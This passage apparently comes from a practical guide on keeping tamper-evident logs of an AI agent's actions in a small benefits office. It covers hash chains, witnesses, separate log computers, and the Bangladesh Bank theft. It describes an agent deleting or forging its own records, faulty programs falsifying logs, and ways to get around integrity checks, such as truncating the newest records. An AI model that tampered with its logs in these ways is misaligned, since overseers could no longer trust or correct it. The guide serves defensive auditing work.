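| Place in the log | Identifier of the previous record | Sequence number | Sequence number |
| Model | Optional | Included, may be blank | Needed |
| Approver | Optional | No field | Needed |
| Action | Name of the tool | Only in the content, if kept | Needed |
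| Target and amount | Hash only | Only in the content, if kept | Needed in readable form |
| Result | One of five outcomes | Only in the content, if kept | Needed, with the other system's reference |
| Written before or after the action | Required | No field | Needed for payments |
| Trust level of the agent | Required | No field | Can do without |
| Amount of reasoning | No field | Required in bytes | Can do without |

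Sharif bans readable inputs and outputs to protect privacy, which would badly hamper an investigation of benefit payments. In his worked example, an agent transfers 500 pounds. The payment record contains the tool's name and a hash of the payment's details. The amount appears only in a different record, in an optional field meant for an action's estimated cost, and the recipient appears nowhere in readable form.

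The hash also protects claimants less than it seems to. The office serves only 8,000 households, so anyone with the case files could hash each household's usual payment and look for a match, unless the program mixed a secret value into each hash.

International guidance from a May 2026 meeting on AI safety in Singapore takes nearly the opposite approach to content. It asks developers to log an agent's inputs, its tool calls with their parameters, its outputs and outcomes, and its reasoning, including plans it rejected. It also warns that a log containing so much sensitive material becomes a target for attackers and needs its own protection. The guidance sets out a principle and prescribes no fields, so a manager could use it to question a supplier, but it is not detailed enough for a technician to build a log from.

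The district office can leave out several of the drafts' fields. Sharif's trust levels belong to an identity scheme he proposes in a separate draft, and an agent outside that scheme would record the lowest level thousands of times a day. Random identifiers are unnecessary while a single program numbers the records. The office can also omit risk and confidence scores, because any that the agent supplies are only more of its own claims. Ruvalcaba suggests comparing the amount of reasoning with the importance of the action that followed, but an office without an analyst would have nobody to interpret the result. The approver's name, which neither draft requires, is more useful than all of these because an auditor looking into case 20417 would probably ask for it first.

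## Placing the log where the agent cannot write

The district office's action records are now detailed enough to support an investigation, but they are kept in a file on the server in the cupboard, where the agent has administrator rights. The agent could delete record 315,610, which shows that nobody approved the new account number in case 20417, then renumber the later records and recalculate their hashes. The shortened log would pass any check the office could make from that file alone.

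*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Buying a separate tracing product may not solve this. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) read the documentation of eleven such products and found none that made its stored records tamper-evident. NovaFabric is a competing system, so its developer has an interest in that finding.

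*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a hash chain helps when the program that writes the log is itself at fault. The researchers altered the program that runs a coding agent so that it left the model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in 14 others. The hash chain passed the program's check in all 28 runs, because the program had calculated the hashes from the false records. A second process, outside the program, also logged the runs, and comparing the two logs exposed the falsification in all 28. An office therefore gains more by moving the log out of the agent's reach than by adding hashes to a log the agent can still reach.

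### Seven places for the log

The places below are in rough order of the money and staff time they require, from least to most. Prices are rough estimates in US dollars for a log that grows by 6 megabytes a day, and import duty can raise the cost of hardware considerably.

| Place | Who can still change or destroy it | Rough cost | Power cuts and poor connections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File on the agent's server | The agent and anyone with the administrator password | Nothing | A cut can leave the last record half written |
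| Same server, separate account | Anyone with the administrator password | An hour or two of the technician's time | The same |
| Write-once discs | Nobody can edit a finished disc, but its keeper can destroy or replace it | $80 in the first year | A cut during writing can ruin the disc |
| Second computer | Whoever has its password or can open its case | Nothing for an old PC, or $150–300 for a small new one with a battery | Needs no internet; stops when the battery runs out |
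| Printed record | Whoever can reach the paper or control the computer that drives the printer | $100–300, then about $50 a year | Prints nothing during a cut |
| Hosted store with a deletion lock | Nobody until the lock expires, unless the account closes | Under $10 a year, plus setup and a connection | Records wait in the office until the connection returns |
| Another institution | That institution's staff | Staff time at both ends | The same, though someone can carry a memory stick |

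The technician already needs to give the agent its own account so that the log can identify it. On a Linux server, the technician can also make the log file append-only. An administrator can remove that setting with one command, so it protects the log only after the agent stops using the administrator account. The setting is free and prevents accidental changes, but it shouldn't be the only protection, because an agent that finds a way to become administrator again can also alter the log.

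A recordable DVD holds 4.7 gigabytes, or more than three years of the office's action records. The office should still write a new disc every week, because the agent can alter any record that is not yet on a disc. Someone should number and sign each disc in ink. Otherwise a person with a DVD writer could replace a disc with an edited copy.

A second computer closes most of that week-long gap, and it suits the district office best. *Event Logging & Threat Detection*, a South Dakota state summary of guidance that CISA and other agencies issued in 2024, recommends keeping logs on a separate part of the network and limiting who can delete or change them. A small office can do this with an old PC in a different locked room. The agent's server sends it each record over a cable. A small program on the PC adds the record to a file with its own timestamp and replies "stored". The PC accepts no other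 instruction over the network. It has no shared folders or remote login, and it shares no password with the server. To change a record, someone has to sit at the PC's keyboard or find a flaw in the program.

For a payment, the office's program should send its "about to pay" entry to the log computer and order the payment from the treasury only after it receives the reply "stored". If the log computer is down, the payment waits. The log computer needs a battery and should restart by itself after a long power cut. It should store the log on an ordinary disk, because memory cards often fail when the power goes off suddenly.

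The office could go further by letting the agent reach the treasury only through the log computer. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends sending important actions through a gateway that the agent does not control and having the gateway write its own record. Here the log computer would hold the treasury password, so every payment order would have to pass through it. Dai and colleagues used a similar setup in one set of tests. The agent's only route out was through the logging process, and no other outside connection succeeded in any of 84 runs. But the log computer would then run more software, which would give an attacker more to exploit, and every payment would depend on it. An office whose technician comes once a fortnight should probably start with the simpler version.

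A fire or burglary could still take both computers, so the office also needs a copy elsewhere. Several cloud companies sell storage with a deletion lock, which blocks deleting or overwriting a file until a date the customer sets. The office should check who can lift the lock. Amazon's "governance" mode allows selected administrators to lift it, while its "compliance" mode allows nobody to, not even the account's owner. Even in compliance mode, the files disappear if the account closes, which can happen if a bill goes unpaid. At two or three cents per gigabyte a month, storing a year of action records would cost around 50 cents a year, but a public office may have no bank card that a foreign company will accept. The lock also prevents the office from removing something it should never have uploaded, such as a claimant's medical letter.

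The ministry, the national audit office or a neighbouring district could hold the copy instead. Even at one megabit per second, a day's records take less than a minute to send. The log computer should send them, because the agent could still tamper with any records waiting on its server. This is the only copy in the table that helps much if the office itself comes under suspicion, provided the office's staff cannot alter it once it is sent. It also puts claimants' data in a second place, so the office should encrypt the copy before it is sent.

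### The printer at Bangladesh Bank

Printed logs appeal to offices that distrust their computers because no program can alter a printed page. At 60 lines to a page, the benefits office could print its 400 daily payments on seven sheets. But anyone who controls the computer that sends those lines to the printer can change them or leave them out before they are printed.

Bangladesh's central bank lost $81 million in February 2016 in a theft that involved this weakness. A printer in a secure room produced a paper record of the bank's transfers. White and Lee report in *The Lazarus heist* that thieves who had broken into the bank's network disabled the printer through the software that controlled it. They then sent 35 transfer orders, worth $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept its dollars. The next morning, staff found that the printer wasn't working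 and assumed it was an ordinary fault.

The thieves may have altered the bank's electronic records as well. According to Fortune's *These Cyber Thieves Hacked the Heart of the Global Financial System* (2016), the British company BAE Systems discovered malware that could delete outgoing transfers from the bank's database, intercept confirmations and manipulate the printouts. BAE had found the malware in a shared collection. It had not examined the bank's servers, and the police had not yet found the software there. The two accounts differ on whether the thieves stopped the printer or changed what it printed. Either way, the paper and electronic records depended on the same systems, which the thieves controlled.

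When staff restarted the printer, it printed urgent messages from the Federal Reserve in New York, which had received orders to empty the bank's account. The thieves could not alter the Federal Reserve's own records, but they had delayed its messages by disabling the printer. By the time the bank tried to reply, it could not reach anyone because it was the weekend.

If the benefits office wants a paper record, it should connect the printer to the log computer, not the agent's server. It should also agree with the treasury on a telephone number for urgent queries, which somebody answers even on a Friday evening. A warning from the treasury is no use if it arrives only through the agent's server.

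### When one technician runs everything

Separation of duties means dividing work so that no single person can both do something and remove the evidence of it. For example, one person approves a payment and another makes it. The district office's technician installs the software, knows the administrator password and would be the obvious person to investigate an incident. If the technician diverted a payment, or an agent obtained the technician's password for the log computer, nobody else in the office could discover it from the log.

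The office can't hire a second technician, but a manager without specialist skills can control the log computer. The technician sets it up, and the manager then changes its password and seals a written copy in an envelope signed across the flap. From then on, the technician, who runs the agent's server, has no access to the log computer, and the manager has no administrator rights on the server. When the log computer needs repair, the manager opens the envelope, notes the time and reason in a paper book, stays in the room and sets a new password afterwards.

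This takes an envelope and perhaps an hour a month. It doesn't stop the manager and the technician from acting together, and most managers wouldn't notice if the technician had left a hidden way into the log computer while setting it up. The nightly copy reduces both risks for any record that has already left the building. If a neighbouring district holds that copy, the office should check that the two districts don't use the same technician, since they quite likely do where technicians are scarce.

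Approvals need the same separation. Zhao describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the separate system that issues permissions has no approval for it. Under the firm's policy, that email is a violation. If the benefits supervisor clicks "approve" in a window that the agent's program displays, the only evidence of the approval comes from the program that needs it.

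A cheap alternative is to print a list of account changes from the log computer, showing each case number and the old and new accounts. The supervisor signs the list before any payment goes to a new account. Zhao accepts one approval for a whole batch if the approval identifies everything it covers. The signature shows that the supervisor approved the list, but not that they read it carefully.

### Records that the office does not write

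Even a perfectly protected log computer stores only what the agent's server sends it. To find what is missing, the office needs independent records, and it needs to know which actions they cover:

| Agent's action | Number per day | Who else has a record | What that record usually leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | 400 | The treasury and the claimant's bank | Whether the household was entitled to the money |
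| Message to a claimant | 400 | The telecom company | What the message said |
| Change to a case file | 600 | Nobody, unless the office passes the change to another agency | Why the agent made the change |
| Look-up | 3,600 | Nobody | Everything |

Only 800 of the 5,000 daily actions, or 16 per cent, reliably leave a trace with an outside party. The best reason to start with these 800 is that they include the actions that move money. The office has only its own log for the other 84 per cent.

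The office should compare its log with the treasury's list in both directions, because a payment that appears only in the log may have failed or never existed. As Zhao shows, disproving a claim about the agent takes less evidence than proving it. For example, one payment on the treasury's list with no match in a complete record of approvals disproves the claim that a supervisor approved every payment. To prove that claim, the office needs evidence of every payment and a valid approval for each.

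An outside record is useful only if the office can get it. Before anything goes wrong, the manager should ask each organisation how long it keeps its records, who may request them and whether a request requires a court order. A telecom company may delete its delivery records within months. Banks often keep their records longer, and investigators relied on bank records after the deletions in Malawi. The treasury should send its list directly to the manager. If the list passes through the agent's server, the agent could edit it to match the log.

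The company that provides a closed model may hold another independent record. In one set of tests, Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's stored copies of all 708 exchanges between the agent's program and the model, and every copy matched their own log exactly. The provider's copies protect against a dishonest operator as well as a faulty program, since an operator can rewrite its own log but not the provider's. An office that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no such copy. Dai and colleagues accept that without one, even their separate log remains under the operator's control.

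The district office is better off than that, because its model runs on a server that the ministry rents. The ministry can keep a copy of every message between the model and the office's program, where nobody in the district can alter it. Those messages include each request to look something up or change a case file, so the copy would cover the actions that no bank or telecom company sees. The office would lose this record if it moved to a smaller model on its own server to save money. A claimant's lawyer may well point out that the ministry still controls the copy.

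The ministry's copy would also contain any false information that the office's program gave the model. Dai and colleagues created this situation by changing a failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. Their record of messages to and from the model therefore showed a pass. A separate record of whether the test process had succeeded revealed the failure in all 11 runs that had one. If the benefits program reported "accepted" for a payment that the treasury had refused, the ministry's copy would show "accepted", and only the treasury's record would show the refusal.

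### Receipts from the receiving service

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes a design called Sello, in which every service an agent uses signs a receipt for what the service received and did. In the benefits office's case, the treasury would be the service and the office would be the agent's owner.

The agent's program would send each payment order with an access token, a digital pass that shows the program may use the treasury's system. The token would also contain the office's public encryption key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the office can decrypt. The token's issuer would sign it, so the agent could not substitute another key. After paying or refusing, the treasury would write a receipt with the time, the type of action, the result, and hashes of the order and the reply. It would encrypt the receipt for the office, sign it with the treasury's own key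 and add it to a public log that only accepts additions. The office could later find its receipts, check their signatures and decrypt them. The agent could not forge a receipt, because it would never have the treasury's signing key.

Receipts need little storage or computing time. Each takes up 467 bytes, so 400 payments a day would produce less than 200 kilobytes, and creating one took about half a millisecond on a laptop. The difficulty is persuading services to issue them. Figuera, an independent researcher who runs the Sello project, says that it had no adoption in 2026 and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. A district office cannot make the national treasury rebuild its payment system.

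Sello also has problems that wider adoption would not fix. An agent that reads case files on its own server calls no outside service, so it leaves no receipt. A service could conspire with the operator and sign a false receipt. The public log could return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten would pass their checks. If the office loses its private key, it can never read its old receipts again, which is a serious risk for an office with one server and frequent power cuts. The standard receipt contains only a hash of the order, so unless the treasury chose to add the amount and the account to the receipt, the office would need its own copy of the order to see them.

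The office can get much of the benefit without this cryptography. The manager could ask the treasury to send its list of payments, with the amount, receiving account and reference for each, every evening to an address that the agent's server cannot reach. The list should also include refused orders, so that split payments are visible.

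## Making later changes visible

The district office's log is now on a separate computer, but the manager could still open the envelope and edit the log. A technician who had left a hidden way in could also edit it. A hash chain makes such an edit visible if someone outside the office holds a copy of one value from the chain.

### How a hash chain works

When record i arrives, the log computer adds to the chain by calculating the hash h(i) = H(h(i-1), record i) and storing it with the record. H is the hash function, and h(i-1) is the previous hash. The first record has no predecessor, so the office picks a starting value and writes it down. The latest hash, called the chain head, depends on every record in the log because each hash is calculated from the one before it.

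SHA-256 is tedious to compute by hand, so this example uses a simpler function. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the record, divides the result by 997 and keeps the remainder. The starting value is 7, and the records are three payments.

| Record | Calculation | Remainder after dividing by 997 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 31 × 7 + 120 = 337 | 337 |
| 450 | 31 × 337 + 450 = 10,897 | 927 |
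| 300 | 31 × 927 + 300 = 29,037 | 124 |

The chain head is 124. If someone changes the second payment from 450 to 150 without changing the hashes, the check fails at that record because the calculation gives 627 and the file has 927. If the person also recalculates the later hashes, the head changes from 124 to 794.

This toy function is too insecure for an office to use, because a forger who changes 450 to 150 can also change the third payment to 627, which returns the head to 124. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement record that restores the head.

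### Why the chain needs a witness

After the forger recalculates the hashes, the file contains payments of 120, 150 and 300 with hashes of 337, 627 and 794, and every hash is correct. Only a witness who wrote down 124 can show that someone has changed the file.

Removing the newest records is easier still, because the forger has nothing to recalculate. If someone deletes the payment of 300, the head becomes 927, which was the correct head before that payment was recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 records. The chain alone exposed them at nine positions but missed them at the last record, because no later record depends on it. These attacks left the other hashes unchanged. A forger who recalculated the chain would have escaped detection at all ten positions.

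The witness should therefore keep the number of the last record as well as the head. If the audit office holds "record 3, head 124" and the log now ends at record 2, a record is missing.

### Cheap ways to witness a head

Each evening, the manager can read the date, the last record number and the head from the log computer's screen. Together they take about 100 characters, which fits in one text message. Nobody can learn anything about a claimant from them, so the office can give them to anyone.

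| Witness | Rough cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bound register signed by two officers | A few dollars a year | The two officers may collude, or sign without looking |
| Text message to the audit office | A few cents a day | Someone may delete the message or lose the phone |
| Newspaper or official gazette | Nothing, or the price of a small notice | It may appear only weekly or monthly |
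| Public timestamp service | Nothing, or a few cents each time | It needs an internet connection, and the office must keep the reply |

The register should be a bound book, because a missing page is easier to notice in a book than in a folder. Copying 64 characters by hand is error-prone, so the manager should print the head on a slip, paste it in and have both officers sign across the edge. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey suggested confirming a new log by reading a hash, cut to 20 digits, over the telephone. They warned that such a short code gives only moderate protection. It makes it harder to forge a match for an existing log, but it doesn't hinder someone who prepares two logs in advance with the same short code. A text message has room for the full hash, so the office can avoid that risk.

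The audit office should copy each message into its own register and telephone the manager if one does not arrive. Publishing in a gazette is slower, but nobody can alter every printed copy. The American company Surety began printing hashes in the New York Times in 1995 for this reason. The benefits office could publish one head a month, since each head covers every earlier record.

A timestamp service receives only the hash and returns a signed statement that the hash existed at a certain time. Many services use a common format, RFC 3161. OpenTimestamps is a free service that uses the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that many computers hold. Using a blockchain directly can be expensive. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of publishing one hash for every 100 records. At their assumed prices, the benefits office's 1.25 million records would cost about $29 a year on a cheaper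 network built on top of Ethereum, and about $86,000 on Ethereum itself. They recommend a public blockchain mainly for parties with no neutral body they all accept, and say others may find a timestamp service cheaper and simpler. The district office has a neutral body, the national audit office, so a daily text message and a monthly notice should be enough.

A daily head leaves up to 5,000 actions exposed, because someone who takes over the log computer just before the evening message can rewrite the whole day without contradicting any witness. An hourly head cuts this to about 208 actions if the agent works around the clock, or 625 if it works only eight hours a day. A printer attached to the log computer could print a head every hour, and the manager could lock the sheet away each evening.

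Frequent heads also help locate a change. If Monday's head still matches the log but Tuesday's doesn't, the earliest altered record is from Tuesday. The office can then compare that day's records with the copy held by the ministry or the neighbouring district.

### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest keeper could maintain two versions of the log. In the toy example, the keeper sends the audit office a head of 124 and gives a claimant's lawyer a log that ends in 794. Each version passes its own check. The lawyer can detect the split by comparing 794 with the head held by the audit office or published in the gazette. In their tests, Bindschaedler and colleagues never detected such a split from a single log, but always detected it once they had published the original's hashes elsewhere.

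Neighbouring offices can also witness each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey proposed that machines send one another their current hashes and record the hashes they receive in their own logs. If two districts did this every evening, anyone who wanted to hide a change to last month's payments in one district's log would also have to rewrite the other's. Any head that the other district had since sent to its own witnesses would then reveal the change. For twenty districts, this takes twenty text messages a day.

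A witness can reveal changes only if someone compares the heads. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), argue that a log is not tamper-evident if nobody examines it, however good its cryptography. Once a month, the audit office could pick a date from its register, ask for the log up to that date, recalculate the head and compare it with the head recorded for that date. An ordinary PC can hash a year's log in minutes. The audit office should use its own copy of the checking program, because whoever altered the log may also have altered the copy at the office that keeps the log.

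### Keys that protect only the past

Suppose the district office sends a clerk to a remote village with the agent on a laptop. The village has no internet connection, so the laptop keeps the log until evening. If the laptop protects every record with the same secret key, anyone who takes it over in the afternoon can find the key, alter the morning's records and protect them again with that key.

The cryptographers Bellare and Yee formalised a property called forward integrity. *VCT* (2026) explains that, under this property, the theft of today's key should not undermine records made before the theft. Schneier and Kelsey's design achieves this by changing the key after every record.

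Before the trip, the laptop and the log computer share a secret starting key, A(0). For each record, the laptop extends the hash chain, then uses its current key to calculate a tag, called a message authentication code, for the new hash. Only someone with that key can produce the right tag. The laptop then hashes the key to make the next one, A(j+1) = H(A(j)), and erases the old key. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so an intruder who arrives after record 500 finds the key for record 501 but cannot forge tags for records 1 to 500. That evening, the log computer recalculates every key from A(0) and checks every tag. The design also encrypts each record with a key derived from A(j), so the intruder cannot read those earlier records either.

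The intruder can still delete records. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) points out that forward integrity alone does not reveal the removal of the newest ones. The village log might seem to end at lunchtime, as if the battery had run out. Hiding the deletion is even easier if the laptop stores beside each record an unencrypted tag covering the log up to that point, because the intruder can cut the log after any record and present its tag as the latest. *Accountability of Things* (2023) proposes that household and industrial devices keep only the latest running hash and send it with each batch of records, so that the intruder cannot recover the earlier hash needed to make a shortened batch look complete.

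*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) lists two burdens of using these keys: checking one record means recreating every key before it, and small devices have difficulty managing the keys. The first hardly matters here, since a PC can recreate 1.25 million keys in seconds. The second is serious, because someone must keep A(0) secret and never lose it, and the laptop must permanently erase old keys. Erasing them is difficult because the laptop has to store the current key on disk to continue after its battery runs out, and data deleted from a disk can often be recovered.

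The district office doesn't need forward-secure keys for its main log. Schneier and Kelsey say their method is useful only where a machine lacks a reliable connection to a trusted one, because a connected machine can send each record away immediately. The cable to the log computer provides that connection. Forward-secure keys are worthwhile on a laptop that spends days in the field, or on the agent's own server if the agent continues with look-ups while the log computer is broken and the records have to wait there.

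### Proving one record without showing the rest

A claimant's lawyer may want proof that record 318,442, the payment on case 20417, is unchanged. With the basic chain, the lawyer would need the full text of other claimants' records to recalculate the head, but a Merkle tree removes that need.

To build the tree, the computer hashes every record, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. The witness keeps that last hash, called the root. Suppose there are four records and the office wants to prove the third. The office gives the lawyer the third record, the hash of the fourth, and the combined hash of the first and second. The lawyer hashes the third record, combines the result with the hash of the fourth, combines that with the hash of the first two, and compares the final hash with the root the witness kept.

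A proof for a log of four records needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. The office's 1.25 million records a year need at most 21, because 2 to the power of 21 (2,097,152) is the first power of two above 1.25 million. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 672 bytes. In Crosby and Wallach's log of 80 million events, a proof took up 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. Their version of the tree can also prove that Tuesday's root covers everything under Monday's, so an auditor can confirm, without rereading the whole log, that nobody has changed earlier records. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. At that rate, it would process a day of the benefits office's records in about three seconds.

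The office can use a simple hash chain instead of a Merkle tree, as long as the chain uses the hash of each record in place of the record's full text. The lawyer then needs record 318,442, Monday's and Tuesday's witnessed heads, and the hashes of Tuesday's other records. For 5,000 records, those hashes total 160 kilobytes, which is small enough to email. A Merkle tree is worth the extra work when a ministry runs one log for many offices, or when outsiders often ask for proof of single records.

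### What recent systems cost to run

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much time and storage a hash chain adds to logs of agents' actions. They recorded 10,000 artificial actions in each of 30 runs on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. A plain log took a median of 20 microseconds per record, and adding a structured format and a hash chain raised this to 48. Storage grew from 272 bytes per record to 477, almost entirely because of the new format, and to 512 with a Merkle tree. At 48 microseconds each, the benefits office's 5,000 daily records would take about a quarter of a second. An old PC might need several times as long, which would still be trivial.

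Speed matters more when a log records every request that programs make to the operating system, which can mean thousands of events a second. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) built Nitro for such logs and ran it on virtual machines with 36 processor cores and 300 gigabytes of memory. In seven deliberately heavy tests, each repeated 30 times, Nitro lost at most 2.2 per cent of its log data, while QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31 and 98 per cent. Adding Nitro's cryptography to a fast ordinary logger raised that logger's losses from under 5 per cent to between 10 and 52 per cent.

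The benefits agent acts about once every six seconds in an eight-hour day, so its log will not be overloaded in this way. A ministry that wants operating-system records from a busy server should test for lost records before relying on them, because an integrity check will not detect the loss.

NovaFabric seals the record of a whole agent run with a signature and a timestamp. Its developer, Seyedkazemi Ardebili, tested it over 100 runs of ten scenarios, using a small open-weight model on a server without a graphics processor. Recording made the runs 3.2 per cent slower on average, but the model's own speed varied so much that the 95 per cent confidence interval ranged from 10.5 per cent faster to 16.9 per cent slower. The test therefore does not show whether recording slows an agent. Each run's record averaged 76 kilobytes. The checks detected all three kinds of tampering he tried: changing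 a field, removing the seal and altering the timestamp. He warns that anyone who holds the signing key can sign a false record, which no later check will detect.

His most useful findings for a small office concern software that failed without reporting an error. An early version failed to record network calls, file changes or human approvals. In a later test, the server replied that it had accepted 41,774 uploads but wrote nothing to its database, because the database had no tables. The district office's program waits for the reply "stored" before it orders a payment, so the log computer should send that reply only after reading the new record back from the disk.

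### When the alarm is false

An integrity check compares exact bytes, so it can fail after a harmless change. The documentation for *waxseal*, a free logging tool for agents, describes a company that added fields to the data it hashed without marking which records used the old format. Every older record then failed the check. The documentation names neither the company nor a source, but the mistake is easy to make. Its other example is beads, an agent-memory tool whose developers accidentally released a change to its database format in August 2026. After they went back to the previous version, the program would not open the changed database, and the only workaround turned off the safety check entirely.

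False alarms are dangerous because staff learn to ignore them. If the district office's check fails after every software update, a forger can wait for the next update and change records then, when staff will ignore the failure. *waxseal* stores a format identifier with each record, and its check has three possible results: intact, broken, or unverifiable because the program doesn't support the format. The office can do much the same by writing a format number in each record and keeping every old version of the checking program. It should also witness a head just before each update. Records from before the update should then still match that head under the old program, and if they don't, the update isn't the cause.

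A clerk who opens the log in a spreadsheet and saves it can also change the hash, because the spreadsheet may turn "152.00" into "152", or the last four digits of an account from "0284" into "284". The hash changes too if a program writes the same data with the fields in a different order, or stores an accented name in a different way that looks identical on the screen. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoided these problems with a format that allows only one way of writing each record. The office can avoid most of them by hashing the exact text it stores and letting clerks work only on copies.

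Software that removes passwords from logs can do similar damage. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, such a filter always deleted three of nine harmless items, including a hash and an identification number, because they looked like secret keys. He has since corrected the rules that caused this. Filters like this should run before the log computer calculates the hash, never on the stored log.

When a check fails, the pattern of the failure usually suggests where to look first:

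| What the check finds | Likely cause | First step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every record from before an update fails | A change of format | Check those records with the old program |
| The last record before a power cut fails | A half-written record | Ask the treasury about any payment it concerned |
| One record fails and later ones pass | A clumsy edit or a damaged disk | Compare the record with the outside copy |
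| Every record passes but a witnessed head differs | Someone recalculated the chain, or copied the head wrongly | Ask a second witness, then find the last head that matches |

The manager should copy the log before anyone tries to repair it. They should treat the last pattern as tampering until a second witness shows otherwise, because an ordinary fault rarely produces thousands of correctly recalculated hashes.

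### When there is only paper

Some offices cannot keep an extra computer running, and the district office's log computer will sometimes break down. In either case, paper can record payments and changes of bank account, but not all 5,000 daily actions. Writing out 400 payments at 30 seconds each would take a clerk more than three hours. During a breakdown, the agent should stop making payments, and a clerk should issue the urgent ones by hand, using prenumbered sheets.

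A printer outside the office numbers the sheets, and the ministry notes which numbers it sent to each district. Clerks use the sheets in order. They cross out a spoiled sheet and keep it, so a gap in the numbers means somebody has removed a sheet. The sequence numbers in the electronic log serve the same purpose.

Control totals help expose changes to a sheet. At the foot, the clerk writes the number of payments, the sum of the amounts, and the sum of the last four digits of the account numbers. For payments of 120, 450 and 300 to accounts ending in 7731, 0284 and 5516, the totals are 3, 870 and 13,531. Changing 450 to 150 reduces the second total to 570. Sending a payment to a different account does not change the second total but will usually change the third. Bookkeepers call the third a hash total, because a sum of account numbers has no meaning of its own. Each sheet starts with the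 totals from the one before, so the last sheet of the day covers them all.

These totals are much weaker than a real hash. Someone who changes 450 to 350 and 300 to 400 leaves the sum at 870. The clerk can catch this by multiplying each amount by its line number before adding, which gives 1,920 for the original sheet and 2,020 for the altered one. A forger with a calculator and enough time can get around this too, so paper totals need a witness as much as a chain head does. Before the office closes, the clerk should telephone the last sheet number and the totals to the audit office, where someone writes them down. The treasury's list provides a separate check on the number of payments and their sum.

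When the log computer is working again, the clerk enters each payment as a late record with its sheet number, and the office keeps the sheets.

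## Deciding how long to keep records and what fits on the disk

The district office's log grows every working day, and the old PC that stores it has about 100 gigabytes free, so someone will eventually have to delete records. Unless the office decides beforehand which records to delete, the choice will depend on the software's default settings or on whoever needs the space first.

### The storage budget

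The budget below assumes 2 kilobytes per action record, 200 kilobytes per action transcript and 32 bytes per hash. The agent works about 250 days a year, but budgeting for 365 days leaves room for busy periods and the extra entry before each payment.

| Item | Size per action | Per day | Per year | Time to fill 100 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action records | 2 KB | 10 MB | 3.65 GB | 27 years |
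| Transcripts | 200 KB | 1 GB | 365 GB | 100 days |
| Hashes | 32 bytes | 160 KB | 58 MB | Over 1,000 years |

The assumed size of an action record looks about right. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) estimates that a million signed event records would take a few gigabytes, or a few kilobytes each. Even at 6 kilobytes a record, the disk would take nine years to fill.

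The transcript figure needs more checking because everything else in the budget is small by comparison. Three recent papers give the length of agents' transcripts in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. *TrajLong* (2026) covers programming and search tasks, *SearchAuditor* (2026) covers search, and *Davinci-Tool* (2026) covers shorter tasks with many different tools. The last two columns convert the papers' token counts at four bytes per token, which is roughly right for English.

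| Transcripts | Tokens per task | Tool calls per task | Per call, each message stored once | Per call, every request stored in full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *TrajLong*, programming | 82,590 | 51.9 | 6 KB | 170 KB |
| *TrajLong*, search | 65,910 | 16.4 | 16 KB | 140 KB |
| *SearchAuditor* | 65,100 | 36.7 | 7 KB | 130 KB |
| *Davinci-Tool* | 9,284 (median) | 6.3 | 6 KB | 20 KB |

The two columns differ so much because the program usually sends the model the whole conversation so far with every request. A log that keeps each request in full therefore stores a claimant's letter again at every later step. Zheng and Yang (2026), who propose a database built for such transcripts in *TrajectoryDB*, identify this repetition as one of the main storage problems. Dai and colleagues encountered it in their tests of coding agents, where two of the three programs rewrote their whole transcript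 file at every step. Saving a copy of the file each time took 7.61 times as much space as the finished transcripts, while saving only the new text took 1.95 times as much.

So 200 kilobytes per transcript is a fair assumption for a wasteful log of long tasks, and 20 kilobytes is a cautious one for a log that stores each message once. None of the three papers measured a benefits agent, and text in Bengali or Amharic takes about three bytes per character, compared with one for English, so the technician should measure a week of real transcripts before anyone buys a disk. At these sizes, storing each message once would cut a year of transcripts from 365 gigabytes to 36.5, which requires a change to the program but no new equipment.

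The program should save each message as it arrives. Zheng and Yang point out that long-running agents often replace earlier messages with a summary to save space, so by the end of a task the conversation may no longer contain a letter that the agent misread.

The office could save still more disk space by not logging what the agent's tools returned, which made up about three-quarters of the text in *SearchAuditor*. In the benefits office, most of that would be case notes that the case-file system already holds. But leaving them out is safe only if that system keeps old versions, because otherwise, once a clerk edits a note, nobody can recover what the agent read.

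A second copy costs little if the program stores each message only once. At two or three cents per gigabyte a month, hosted storage for a year of action records and transcripts would cost about $10 to $15 a year, compared with $90 to $130 if the program stored every request in full. The office could instead buy two one-terabyte external disks and keep one in another building. The pair might cost $120 to $200, and each could hold two and a half years of records even if the program stored every request in full. These are rough estimates, and the office needs a local quotation.

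### How long before anyone notices

The retention period is how long the office keeps a record before it may destroy it. This period should cover the longest likely delay before anyone discovers a problem, plus the time it takes to request and copy the records, so that they still exist when somebody asks for them.

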